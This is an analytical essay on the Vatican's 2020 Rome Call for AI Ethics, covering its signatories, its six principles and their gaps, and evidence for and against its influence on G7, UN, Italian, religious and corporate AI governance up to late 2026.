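# The influence of the Rome Call for AI Ethics on international AI governance

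## What the Rome Call asks for and how its influence can be tested

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a short voluntary statement of principles on artificial intelligence. Five people signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020. The Academy is a Vatican body that advises on ethics and the life sciences, and it had earlier worked on subjects such as stem cells, abortion and the end of life. In April 2021 Pope Francis set up the non-profit RenAIssance Foundation to promote the Call, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). More companies, universities and religious leaders have signed since then.

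### The launch and the first signatories

The Academy wrote the draft. McCormick (2020) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* that Microsoft hosted the Academy's representatives and gave them feedback while they worked on it. At least one company therefore had a chance to comment on the principles before endorsing them, which matters when assessing whether signing changed anything at Microsoft.

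The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* lists five people: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Academy; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister.

The significance of Pisano's signature is easy to overstate. The launch press release, the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), lists her under "Italian Government", and the Foundation's website now counts the Ministry of Innovation among the signatories. Vatican News' *PAV marks first anniversary of “Rome Call AI” document* (2021) reports that the minister signed. This narrower description is safer because the text is voluntary and nothing in it binds the Italian state.

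The Fortune article *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) reported that David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, also signed the Call. The Foundation's list and the launch release both mention Sassoli as attending the event but not as a signatory.

Francis is not on the list either. He endorsed the Call in a letter, according to RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020), and Paglia read out the Pope's speech on the day of the signing. Three days earlier, Paglia had told reporters that the Call was "not an official text of the Academy", according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). He described it as a document of shared commitments that the Academy was proposing to others.

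### What is in the text

After an introduction, the Call has three parts. The first, on ethics, starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states that all people are born free and equal in dignity. It then says that to count as progress, technology must leave nobody out, aim at the good of every person, and care for the planet. It adds that people should know when they are dealing with a machine.

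The part on education is mostly about schools and access. It covers courses that mix the humanities with science and technology, lifelong learning for the elderly, offline services during the switch to digital ones, and tools that help people with disabilities to learn and live more independently.

The part on rights holds most of what a government could act on, and it ends with the six principles.

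| Principle | What the 2020 text requires | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | People can find out why a system gave the result it did |
| Inclusion | Attention to the needs of all human beings | The benefits reach everyone, including people whom developers tend to overlook |
| Responsibility | Designers and deployers of AI must act responsibly and openly | Some person or organisation answers for what a machine does |
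| Impartiality | No creating bias and no acting on it | A system does not treat people worse because of, say, their race or sex |
| Reliability | AI systems must work reliably | A system does its job consistently |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Intruders cannot easily tamper with a system, and its operators handle personal data with care |

Few people would object to any of these principles, which is part of the difficulty. Kahn pointed out that the drafters never settled whether a system must be explainable to its makers, its users, or the people its output affects. He added that researchers disagree about how to measure reliability. The first row of the table requires systems to be explainable only "in principle", and Paolo Benanti, the priest and ethicist who became one of the Call's main promoters, had conceded at the Holy See Press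 Office that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least.

The drafters go a little further on transparency in the body of the text, where they propose a "duty of explanation". If a bank used an algorithm to decide on loans, for example, a rejected applicant could learn what criteria the system applied and what the bank built it to achieve. The purpose is the more interesting part, since a system can apply its criteria perfectly while serving an aim the applicant would want to contest. But the drafters wrote only that it would be essential "to consider" some form of this duty. The EU's data protection regulation had also, since 2018, included a version of the idea that people should get information about the logic of automated decisions.

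The Rome Call also asks for new forms of regulation to promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles, especially for technologies with a higher risk of affecting human rights. Its only example is facial recognition. It does not propose a ban or describe what the rules should contain. Still, two large technology companies signed a document that asks for legal regulation.

The Rome Call asks developers to adopt an "algor-ethical" vision from the beginning, which it explains as ethics by design. A few lines later it defines "algor-ethics" (now usually "algorethics") more loosely, as the ethical use of AI according to the six principles. Three days before the Call, Benanti had described something much more demanding to reporters, a way to make judgments of good and bad computable in a language that machines can use. The Call contains no method for doing that.

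### What the text leaves out

The Rome Call sets no deadlines, and the only date in it is the date of the signing. It does not require signatories to publish anything about their conduct or let outsiders examine their systems. It also sets no penalty for a company that ignores all six principles, and does not provide for removing that company from the list of signatories.

In the Pontifical Academy for Life document, the sentences with "must" are mostly about AI systems, which must be explainable and work reliably. Of the six principles, only responsibility specifies who has to act, namely those who design and deploy AI. The sponsors' own undertaking is a single sentence in which they "express their desire to work together" to promote algor-ethics. This commits them to very little, whereas Benanti had told reporters that IBM and Microsoft would sign up to having ethical principles present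 in the products they develop and sell. Paglia also spoke of costs that companies would bear, but did not name any.

The 2020 text has not changed, but the RenAIssance Foundation now words the commitment more firmly. *The call*, on the Call's website, states that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. The Foundation has also reworded some of the principles. Transparency now requires that systems be "understandable to all", without the earlier qualifier "in principle", and accountability has replaced responsibility.

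The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us*, as the page stood in November 2026, goes beyond the 2020 text and sets something closer to a follow-up duty. Organisations that endorse the Call must make concrete commitments to apply its principles, promote them to possible new signatories, and report the initiatives they undertake. The Foundation also looks for organisations that have not acted incompatibly with the principles. But the page gives no reporting deadline, no named recipient for the reports, no outside checker and no consequence for an organisation that doesn't report.

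There is little evidence that the reporting duty has much force in practice. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), which covers October 2022 to October 2023, describes conferences, new signatures and a study centre, but not how signatories had applied the principles. "Concrete commitments" can also be quite undemanding. When the Roya Institute, a human rights organisation, joined in January 2026, the commitments it listed included taking part in global conversations on AI ethics and raising public awareness, "within its capacity".

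The total number of signatories to the Rome Call is hard to establish. The RenAIssance Foundation's home page gave no total on 5 December 2026. The foundation's *Supporters* lists 20 individual endorsers, which doesn't show how many organisations have signed, and its *Civil society* lists groups without a count. A total would mostly measure attention, and changes in how endorsers work would be better evidence of influence.

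Two remarks by Pope Leo XIV describe what the Call lacks, though neither has to be a criticism of it. In October 2026 he told a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions able to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent supervision and clear mechanisms of responsibility (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). Earlier that year he had written in an encyclical, a formal papal letter, that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract" (quoted in PBS, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*).

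### How an unenforced text could still matter

Lawyers call documents like the Rome Call soft law, meaning principles, codes and pledges that set expectations without being legally binding. Soft law can still have effects, because legislators sometimes write its norms into binding law. The legal study *New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* examines how the European Commission's draft AI law incorporated ethical norms that had first circulated outside binding law.

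At the launch, Paglia said that one of his aims was to help develop a common language. If a phrase from the Call appeared in a statute or a summit declaration, that would be evidence that he had succeeded.

The Call could also have influence by bringing people together. Kelly told McCormick that he knew of no earlier case in which the Vatican had set out guidelines for a technology and invited big technology companies to sign. Rivals, officials and clergy who meet at a signing may plausibly go on to cooperate on something else. This influence would be hard to document because they might never mention the Call in their later work.

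Officials sometimes want to act but need a reason that their colleagues or voters will accept. A minister who already favours rules on facial recognition can point out that the Vatican, Microsoft and IBM have all endorsed the idea of regulating it. Stuart Madnick, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, doubted that people agree much on what a word like "transparency" means, but told McCormick that the Church might have "enough of a sounding box" to focus people's attention.

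Finally, critics can quote the Call against its signatories. As early as the day of the launch, Kahn noted that Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, and that some of the military work the company would host, such as drone targeting, might conflict with the Vatican's principles. Journalists could have criticised the contract without the Call, but with the Call they could also compare it with commitments Microsoft had signed.

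Soft law can also work against regulation. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical pledges that improve a company's reputation or delay regulation while its conduct stays the same. Microsoft and IBM also belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group with its own principles, and Kahn reported that some critics accused that group of using its influence to weaken government rules. It is harder to accuse the Call's text of this because it asks for regulation, but its signatories could endorse that request and still lobby against particular rules.

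### Four tests of influence

Developments in AI governance after February 2020 were not necessarily effects of the Call. Four questions help test whether it influenced them.

The first test is whether a later text or decision names the Call. A citation proves that somebody knew of it and thought it worth mentioning, but not that the Call changed the outcome, because people also cite documents to justify decisions they have already made.

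If a later text does not name the Call, shared wording can still be evidence of influence, but only if that wording is rare elsewhere.

The third question, timing, can rule out influence but cannot establish it. The comparison needs to consider when rules were planned as well as when they took effect. The Wall Street Journal, McCormick's paper, reported on EU plans for facial recognition rules on 20 February 2020, eight days before the Rome Call was signed, so the plans predate the Call even if the rules took effect after it.

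The last and usually hardest question is whether another cause explains the result better. Kahn noted that by the Rome Call's launch, governments, companies and campaign groups had spent three years publishing AI principles. A later document that favours transparency and fairness could have drawn on one or more of them.

For example, if a government's 2022 AI strategy repeatedly used the phrase "human-centred AI", this would be almost no evidence of the Call's influence, even though the strategy came later and was similar in spirit. The OECD had already included "human-centred values" in its AI principles in May 2019, nine months before the Call was signed. The phrase "human-centred" also does not appear in the 2020 text of the Call, which refers instead to keeping human beings and nature "at the heart" of innovation.

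"Algorethics" is much stronger evidence of the Call's influence than "human-centred", as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before reading a strategy, we put the chance that the Call influenced it at 10%. If 60% of influenced strategies would use "human-centred", and 50% of the others would too, finding the phrase raises that chance only to about 12%. If 20% of influenced strategies would use "algorethics", but only 0.1% of the others would, finding that word raises it to about 96%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of use, which is close to one for a common phrase.

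The real rates are unknown, and the second calculation depends heavily on who is writing. Benanti called for an "algorithm-ethics" before anyone signed the Call, and Francis used "algor-ethics" in his remarks, so a Vatican speaker's use of the word may only reflect Vatican usage. The word would be much stronger evidence of the Call's influence in a text by a finance ministry or a UN committee with no Vatican author. The word's absence is weaker evidence against influence, since a diplomat might well take an idea from the Call without using such an odd-looking word.

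## Evidence from G7 and United Nations documents

### Italy's promise to the other G7 leaders

On 26 April 2024 Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, announced that Pope Francis would attend the G7 leaders' summit in Apulia in June. Italy was chairing the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, that year. In the official statement, *G7* (Italian Government, 2024), Meloni described the Rome Call as part of a "path" towards putting algorethics into practice and promised to bring that path to the other leaders' attention.

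Italy's prime minister cited the Rome Call by name as a reason for inviting the Pope to the G7 summit, which made him the first pope to take part in one. The Call may not have been the main reason, since an Italian prime minister hosting a summit would have many others for inviting the Pope.

Meloni predicted that Francis's presence would make "a decisive contribution" to a regulatory, ethical and cultural framework for AI, but she did not say that Italy would ask the other leaders to endorse the Call or include its principles in their joint text.

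In *Prime Minister Meloni’s speech at the 78th United Nations General Assembly*, Meloni (2023) said that governments must guarantee "the practical application of the concept of “Algor-ethics”", and listed this among the themes Italy planned for its G7 presidency. She did not mention the Rome Call, but the Call's website reported the speech and described algorethics as the word behind the Call (Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2023).

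They were probably right to see a connection, because in April 2024 Meloni used almost the same phrase about practical application and this time named the Call. The word is also stronger evidence coming from a politician than from a Vatican official. It is unclear from the speech whether she got it from the Call itself, from Francis or from Benanti.

### What Francis told the summit

Francis spoke on 14 June 2024 at the outreach session, the part of the summit open to invited guests. Few occasions would have been better for drawing attention to the Call, because his audience included the leaders of ten countries outside the G7 and the heads of the UN, the OECD, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the African Development Bank.

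Much of the address, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), rests on a distinction between choosing and deciding. Francis argued that a machine can choose among options by applying criteria or statistics, but only people can decide, because a decision requires practical judgment about what is at stake. His example was software that helps judges determine whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts reoffending from data that can include ethnic origin and credit rating, so it may build in prejudice, and it can't account for people's capacity to change in surprising ways.

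Francis mentioned the Call later, when he addressed how countries that disagree about values could agree on ethics for AI. He argued that people who can't settle on one set of values can still find shared principles for resolving dilemmas. He offered the Call as a platform for such principles that could win support from cultures, religions, international organisations and large companies. He did not ask the leaders to sign it or adopt its six principles.

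The Pope's most specific demand was a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. This demand does not come from the Call, whose 2020 text does not mention weapons. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, had argued against such weapons at UN arms talks for years before the Call. If the G7 had agreed to a ban, the agreement would have been evidence of the Pope's influence and only very indirectly of the Call's.

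### What the leaders agreed

The G7 published two relevant texts, a short summary of the outreach session and a 36-page leaders' communiqué. The communiqué sets out what the seven governments had agreed on subjects ranging from Ukraine to plastic pollution.

| What Francis raised | What the leaders wrote |
|---|---|
| The Rome Call and algor-ethics | Neither text contains either term |
| People must keep control of decisions | AI must not interfere with judges' decision-making power |
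| A ban on lethal autonomous weapons | More states should endorse declarations on responsible military use of AI |
| AI could increase injustice between advanced and developing nations | Support for closing digital divides and for an Italian-backed AI Hub |

In the outreach summary, the G7 (2024) leaders thanked Francis for an "invaluable intervention" that "enriched and steered the discussion". This is the strongest official statement that his speech had any effect, but hosts often praise distinguished guests this way, and the leaders named no decision that changed because of the speech. They also called for "human-centric, ethic AI that is transparent" and respects workers' and human rights. Francis would have agreed with these aims, as would almost anyone who had written AI principles in the previous five years.

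The communiqué is the more important text because it contains the commitments. The G7 leaders used one sentence of it to thank Francis for his presence and contribution. They based the AI section mainly on the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own work on advanced AI. Japan had launched that process in 2023, and it had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The leaders asked for help from the OECD, which was working on a reporting framework for the code.

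The omission of the Rome Call is more meaningful because the AI section names many other outside initiatives, including the Global Partnership on AI, the AI Seoul Summit, a General Assembly resolution, and two declarations on military AI. The country chairing the G7 had also promised to draw attention to the Rome Call. The AI section does not use the word "ethical", although the leaders endorsed "the ethical use of AI" in the section on health.

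The leaders recognised a need for a framework for responsible military use of AI and encouraged more states to endorse the two declarations. This falls short of what Francis wanted, because a government can endorse responsible use of autonomous weapons and keep developing them.

The sentence about judges seems to match Francis's speech most closely, since he used home confinement as an example. However, the G7 leaders introduced the sentence with a reference to the Venice Justice Group, which G7 justice ministers had set up in May, a month before the speech. The wording may well have come from the ministers' work.

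The speech is unlikely to have affected the communiqué, because officials negotiate most of a G7 communiqué before the leaders arrive, and the leaders published this one on the day of the speech. Any influence from the Call more likely came in the preceding months, when Italian officials were chairing the negotiations.

The G7's agenda on AI was broadly the same before and after the Pope's speech. In March 2024, six weeks before Meloni's statement, digital ministers of the G7 (2024) committed to advancing the Hiroshima framework. They met again in October, four months after the speech, and in the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) they described their task as following up the March commitments on AI in the public sector, digital government, digital identity and the Hiroshima AI Process.

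Francis may have had more effect in private. He had ten bilateral meetings scheduled around the session, including with Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi. The published programme does not list the subjects of these meetings, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably left less time for AI.

### Jobs, development and later summits

Two practical results of the Italian G7 presidency fit the concerns of the Rome Call, and its promoters might credit them to the Call.

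In their 2024 communiqué, the G7 leaders asked their labour ministers to write an action plan on AI in the world of work, covering decent jobs, workers' rights and retraining. The Rome Call also recommends lifelong learning in its section on education, and lists inclusion as one of its principles. This overlap may not reflect the Call's influence, because concern about AI's effect on jobs was widespread by 2024. Meloni had already raised it in her 2023 UN speech, warning at some length that AI could replace human intellect and make more and more people unnecessary.

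The follow-up to the plan went to other institutions. L7 and B7, the official G7 groups for trade unions and employers, welcomed a joint mandate for the International Labour Organization and the OECD to report on how governments carry out the plan. An outside assessment, the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), scored each member on the leaders' promise that AI would foster "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work, giving Canada full marks and France a partial score. Commitments in a communiqué can receive this kind of attention, but the Call did not.

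The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, an Italian project with the UN Development Programme, aims to help partner countries build their own AI industries and skills. Meloni had centred Italy's development policy on Africa through the Mattei Plan, her government's programme of investment and cooperation there. That policy is a simpler explanation for the Hub than the Call is, although one could connect the Hub with the Call's demand that technology leave nobody out. Neither the communiqué nor the outreach summary links the Hub to the Call, and Meloni did not mention the Hub when she praised the Call in April.

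The Hub has continued to appear in G7 texts more than the Call has. In their 2025 statement on AI, the G7 leaders named six initiatives through which they would help other countries gain access to the technology, including the Hub and the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. The Call is not on the list, but it would have been an odd fit because the listed programmes mostly provide money, computing power and training.

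The G7's emphasis had also moved by then. The UK Government's *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) lists AI for growth, quantum technologies, a competitive digital economy and supply chains as the topics that digital ministers covered in Montréal that December. In 2026 the ministers returned to subjects closer to the Vatican's concerns, such as children's safety online and manipulative chatbots. According to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*, they also reaffirmed the Hiroshima process and its reporting framework. Unlike the Call, that process gives officials recurring work, and its support under Italian, Canadian and French presidencies suggests that initiatives survive in the G7 when officials have such work to do.

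Shortly after Pope Leo XIV was elected in May 2025, Meloni told him by telephone that Italy would keep working with the Holy See on ethical, human-centred AI. Decode39's *Meloni pledges ethical AI alliance with Pope Leo XIV* links this pledge to the 2024 summit and the Rome Call. The Call seems to have mattered more to Italy's relations with the Vatican than to its negotiations with G7 partners.

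### What the Holy See has told the UN

The Holy See is an observer at the UN, so it can speak in many meetings but cannot vote in the General Assembly. When one of its diplomats cites the Call, this shows that the Vatican is promoting the document, not that the UN has accepted it.

At a UN forum in New York on 7 May 2025, the Holy See's delegation said that the use of AI should respect principles "such as those" in the Call, and listed transparency, impartiality, inclusion and accountability (Holy See Mission, 2025). The term "accountability" comes from the RenAIssance Foundation's later wording of the principles. The delegation relied more on *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from earlier that year, which it cited three times.

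A year later, on 19 June 2026, the Holy See Mission (2026) addressed Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the co-chairs of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It quoted Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published the month before, but did not mention the Call. However, it argued that ethics must inform technical work "from the outset", which is essentially the Call's idea of ethics by design.

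The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The Holy See's observer there, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, asked for transparency in automated decisions and a chain of accountability from developers to deployers. De Carvalho (2026) reports in *Robust governance on AI is needed to ensure it serves humanity* that Balestrero was echoing the encyclical. Neither de Carvalho nor the Pope's message to the AI for Good summit, held in Geneva the same week, mentions the Rome Call. The message introduced a video about the encyclical (Holy See Press Office, *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

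A handful of statements is too little evidence to conclude that the Vatican has dropped the Call. The conclave to choose Francis's successor began on the day of the New York statement in May 2025. By the summer of 2026 the new pope had issued an encyclical on this subject, which a papal diplomat would naturally quote. Still, if even the Holy See's diplomats now prefer to cite another text, other governments have less reason to pick up the Call from them.

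### What UN bodies have adopted

The relevant UN texts share a good deal of vocabulary with the Call, but borrowing is usually not the best explanation.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Both the Recommendation and the Call include transparency, fairness, privacy and human responsibility among their principles. But UNESCO's member states had decided to prepare the Recommendation in November 2019, three months before the signing in Rome, so the Call can't have prompted the project. It could in principle have influenced the drafting in 2020 and 2021, but these ideas were already widely shared by then.

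The General Assembly passed its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other countries backed the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Its central phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, uses the same three adjectives as the title of an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed five months earlier. Since the United States led the drafting, its own policy is enough to explain the wording, without any influence from the Vatican.

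In September 2024, governments agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body, had recommended similar institutions earlier that month. The panel and the dialogue are the UN's most important practical steps on AI so far, and the Call proposes neither.

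The Human Rights Council's resolution 63/15 of October 2026 comes closest to the Call in language. It states that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" to the design and governance of AI, and it also supports transparency, explainability and accountability. In *Towards a global AI human rights law*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, law professor Yuval Shany says the resolution's sources include the two main UN human rights treaties, the UN's principles on business and human rights, the Global Digital Compact, the Scientific Panel's preliminary report and UNESCO's work. Shany does not list the Call. A summary may leave out a minor reference, but the listed sources are enough to account for the resolution's wording.

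The Council also passed resolutions on new digital technologies in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, so its work on the subject began before the Call. The Call itself starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, so the Vatican most likely borrowed the term "dignity" from the UN.

When the Holy See's delegation cited the Call in May 2025, it did not point to any UN resolution or report that had taken it up. This also suggests that none had, because diplomats like to quote language that governments have already agreed, which is harder to object to.

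### Paolo Benanti's posts

A better case for the Rome Call's influence at the UN and in Italy rests on Benanti's role. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him to the advisory body that later wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*. Benanti was then scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, and *RenAIssance Foundation's scientific director in the UN AI Advisory Body* (Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2023) describes him as one of the Call's "main inspirers".

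Benanti then took posts with the Italian government. On 5 January 2024 he became chair of its Commission on AI for Information, which deals with AI in news and publishing, according to the Pontifical Gregorian University (2024), where he teaches. ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024) noted that he was the only Italian on the UN body. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* reported that in June 2026 he joined a 13-member committee that is updating Italy's national AI strategy.

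So a leading promoter of the Call has had repeated opportunities to influence people who write AI policy. This makes it more believable that ideas from the Call reached officials who never cited it.

The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* describes Benanti as a Franciscan and a university lecturer. His biography there covers his research on the ethics of technology and his earlier work on an Italian government task force on AI, but mentions neither the Call nor the RenAIssance Foundation. It does not show that the Call led to his appointments, and he might have been a natural choice for them if the Call had never existed.

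Benanti's seat on the UN body also does not show that his ideas prevailed. He was one of 39 listed members, and several of the others had helped with competing sets of principles. Virginia Dignum had advised the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim had worked on UNESCO's Recommendation, and Arisa Ema had belonged to the council behind Japan's principles for human-centric AI. Crediting Benanti with a sentence about human dignity in the final report would require ruling them out as its source. Microsoft, one of the Call's first signatories, also had an employee on the body, Natasha Crampton, but she was there as the head of the company's own responsible AI programme.

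Meloni spoke of algor-ethics at the UN a month before Benanti joined the advisory body and more than three months before he chaired her government's commission. If he was the source of the word, he must have passed it on before he held either position.

Drafts, minutes or the recollections of other members could settle some of this. Those concerning the Italian strategy may be slow to appear because the committee's members signed a confidentiality agreement. Their mandate runs until 31 January 2027, and the government can extend it. If the new strategy cites the Call or adopts its six principles, that will be much better evidence of the Call's influence than Benanti's membership of the committee, although it will still be hard to separate the Call's influence from his.

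## The Call in religious and corporate discussion of AI

### Other faiths sign

The Catholic Church was the only religious body involved in the Rome Call at its 2020 launch. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed on 10 January 2023 at an event in the Vatican, which the RenAIssance Foundation organised with the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. The speakers included Pope Francis, Forum president Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Rabbinate's council.

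Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed the Call on 30 April 2024 on behalf of the Church of England, one of more than 40 self-governing churches in the Anglican Communion. The Catholic publication Light of Truth quoted him as saying that advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers".

Ten weeks later, sixteen more religious leaders signed the Call at a two-day meeting in Hiroshima. The organisers counted eleven world religions there. The Vatican's press release, *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), names Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith among the eastern ones. A co-organiser's version of the release, Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), omits Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Both lists end with "many other", so they may not conflict.

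The Abu Dhabi Forum and the Israeli rabbinate's commission had helped organise the 2023 event, and both returned as co-organisers in Hiroshima, nine months into the war in Gaza. This is good evidence that the Call can bring people together, since it was the subject of both meetings. It would matter more for AI governance if the partners had then acted together, for example by pressing a government for a particular law. No such plan appears in the Hiroshima press releases.

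Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, also praised the Call there. According to the Vatican's release from the first day, he said that it "embodies the spirit needed for global AI governance" and was aligned with the Secretary-General's efforts. This is much warmer than anything in the UN resolutions, but guest speakers at a signing usually praise the document, and the two efforts could be aligned without either having influenced the other.

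### The two Hiroshima texts

The four organising partners presented the Hiroshima Appeal on the second day. It repeated that people should use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and urged the international community to settle conflicts peacefully and stop all armed conflicts immediately. The Appeal adds little to the Call's treatment of AI.

The Hiroshima Addendum is more useful because it applies each of the Call's six principles to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Paolo Benanti presented it on the first day, and AsiaNews' *Religions and Big Tech in Hiroshima for an ethics of artificial intelligence* described it as a complement to the 2020 text.

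In Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, transparency means that users can immediately recognise machine-made content, however realistic it looks. Inclusion now covers the world's different cultures, traditions and languages. Accountability changes the most, because the addendum asks for standards to certify the source and authenticity of digital content and for a reliable way to trace its history, which a regulator could act on. The other three principles hardly change, and the entry on reliability mostly asks for "special attention" to it.

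But the idea of tracing the origin of content was already familiar. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, unrelated to this meeting except for the city, had asked developers for content authentication and provenance tools in October 2023. EU legislators had also approved labelling rules for deepfakes before the religious leaders met. The Addendum is therefore an unlikely source of any government's current requirement to label AI-generated video.

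### Whether the Call represents most people

In a Vatican release, the organisers concluded that the Call's platform is "representative of most people on the planet". They cited a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, and said that leaders representing all major religions had signed the Call.

The 85 percent figure measures how many people identify with a religion, which has no direct bearing on what they think about AI. It includes Hindus who have never heard of the Call and Catholics who have read it and think "algorethics" is a bad idea.

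Treating the signatories as representatives of whole religions is also a problem. Hinduism, Buddhism and Islam have no central authority that could sign for all their followers. Even Welby, who had a clearly defined office, signed only for his own church. Where a religion does have one leader and a firm teaching, followers often disagree with the teaching, as many Catholics do on contraception.

A survey could test the claim by asking believers whether they know of the Call, whether they agree with it, and whether their leader's signature mattered to them. Without one, the signatures show only that some prominent leaders from many traditions endorsed six broad principles. Their endorsement could still have practical effects, because religious bodies run schools and hospitals and hold investments. A hospital group that refused to buy diagnostic software because nobody could explain its results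 would be better evidence of influence than the 85 percent figure.

### The Call in later Catholic teaching

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note comparing artificial and human intelligence. Its chapter on the ethics of AI does not name the Call or use the word "algorethics", although Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, describes the note as a summary of earlier statements by the Pope and Vatican authorities.

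A footnote in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) may show the Call's influence. It quotes a March 2023 speech in which Francis welcomed growing agreement on "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". If equity stands for impartiality, this list includes all of the Call's principles except responsibility, and the sentence that the footnote supports mentions accountability. Francis had spoken at the Jewish and Muslim signing of the Call two months before that speech, so he may well have had the Call in mind. But he presented the values as a wider consensus, which they were by 2023.

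Another footnote cites the papal speech that Archbishop Paglia read out on the day of the Call's launch, to support the point that efficiency never justifies violating human dignity. The chapter on ethics leaves out the Call itself.

There are plausible reasons for this. Vatican writers build their teaching mainly on scripture, councils and popes, and Paglia had said that the Call was not even an official text of the Academy. A pledge signed by Microsoft is also an awkward authority for Catholic doctrine. However, the document also recommends an academic book on AI by a Vatican research group, so its sources were not limited to official teaching.

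Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026. The Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro compares it with *Antiqua et Nova* and says it differs mainly in scope and authority, because an encyclical carries the full weight of Catholic social teaching (Spadaro, 2026). The Call never had that authority, and even a citation in the encyclical would not give it any. A bishop or Catholic university that wants to quote the Church on AI now has a much better source than the Call.

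Leo also approved a Vatican commission on AI that month. It brings together seven Vatican bodies, coordinated by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a department that works on social questions, according to the Missouri Catholic Conference's *Pope Launches Vatican Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Academy for Life, which wrote the Call, does not lead the commission. The commission's job is to coordinate the Holy See's response to AI and the Church's own use of it, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Dicastery announced the commission's first meeting on 26 June.

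The Call offers companies and other religions something to sign, which neither the encyclical nor the commission quite does. It has continued to gain signatories under Leo, with Salesforce signing in October 2025 and the Roya Institute in January 2026. The Call therefore seems to have survived as a list that organisations can join, while the encyclical has largely replaced it as the text that people quote.

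A declaration from July 2026 fits this reading. Nobel laureates, scientists, former heads of state and religious leaders adopted *The Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace* at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which more than 200 people attended. In *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio*, Dumont (2026) reported for Inter Press Service that the encyclical had inspired the declaration, which opposes leaving AI solely to military or commercial interests and calls for international cooperation.

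A broad alliance signed a text on AI and human dignity in Rome's city hall, a setting that suited the Call very well. However, the encyclical was only two months old and in the news, and the Assembly was about war, while the 2020 Call does not mention weapons. The Declaration is also only one case, and a meeting on schools or hiring software might have drawn on the Call.

Leo said in October 2026 that many principles are already known and that the world lacks institutions. His argument gives the Academy little reason to collect more signatures for the Call, a statement of principles, unless it also builds a way to check whether signatories follow it. The new commission is an institution, but it coordinates the Vatican's own work and cannot provide the independent supervision of AI that Leo described.

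### What later corporate signatories said

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, signed the Call on 24 April 2024. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, said that the Call's principles "align with Cisco's core belief" that technology needs a foundation of trust. In his statement in the Holy See Press Office's release, he did not mention anything that Cisco would do differently. Paglia said he hoped to combine Cisco's "already present corporate commitment" with the Call.

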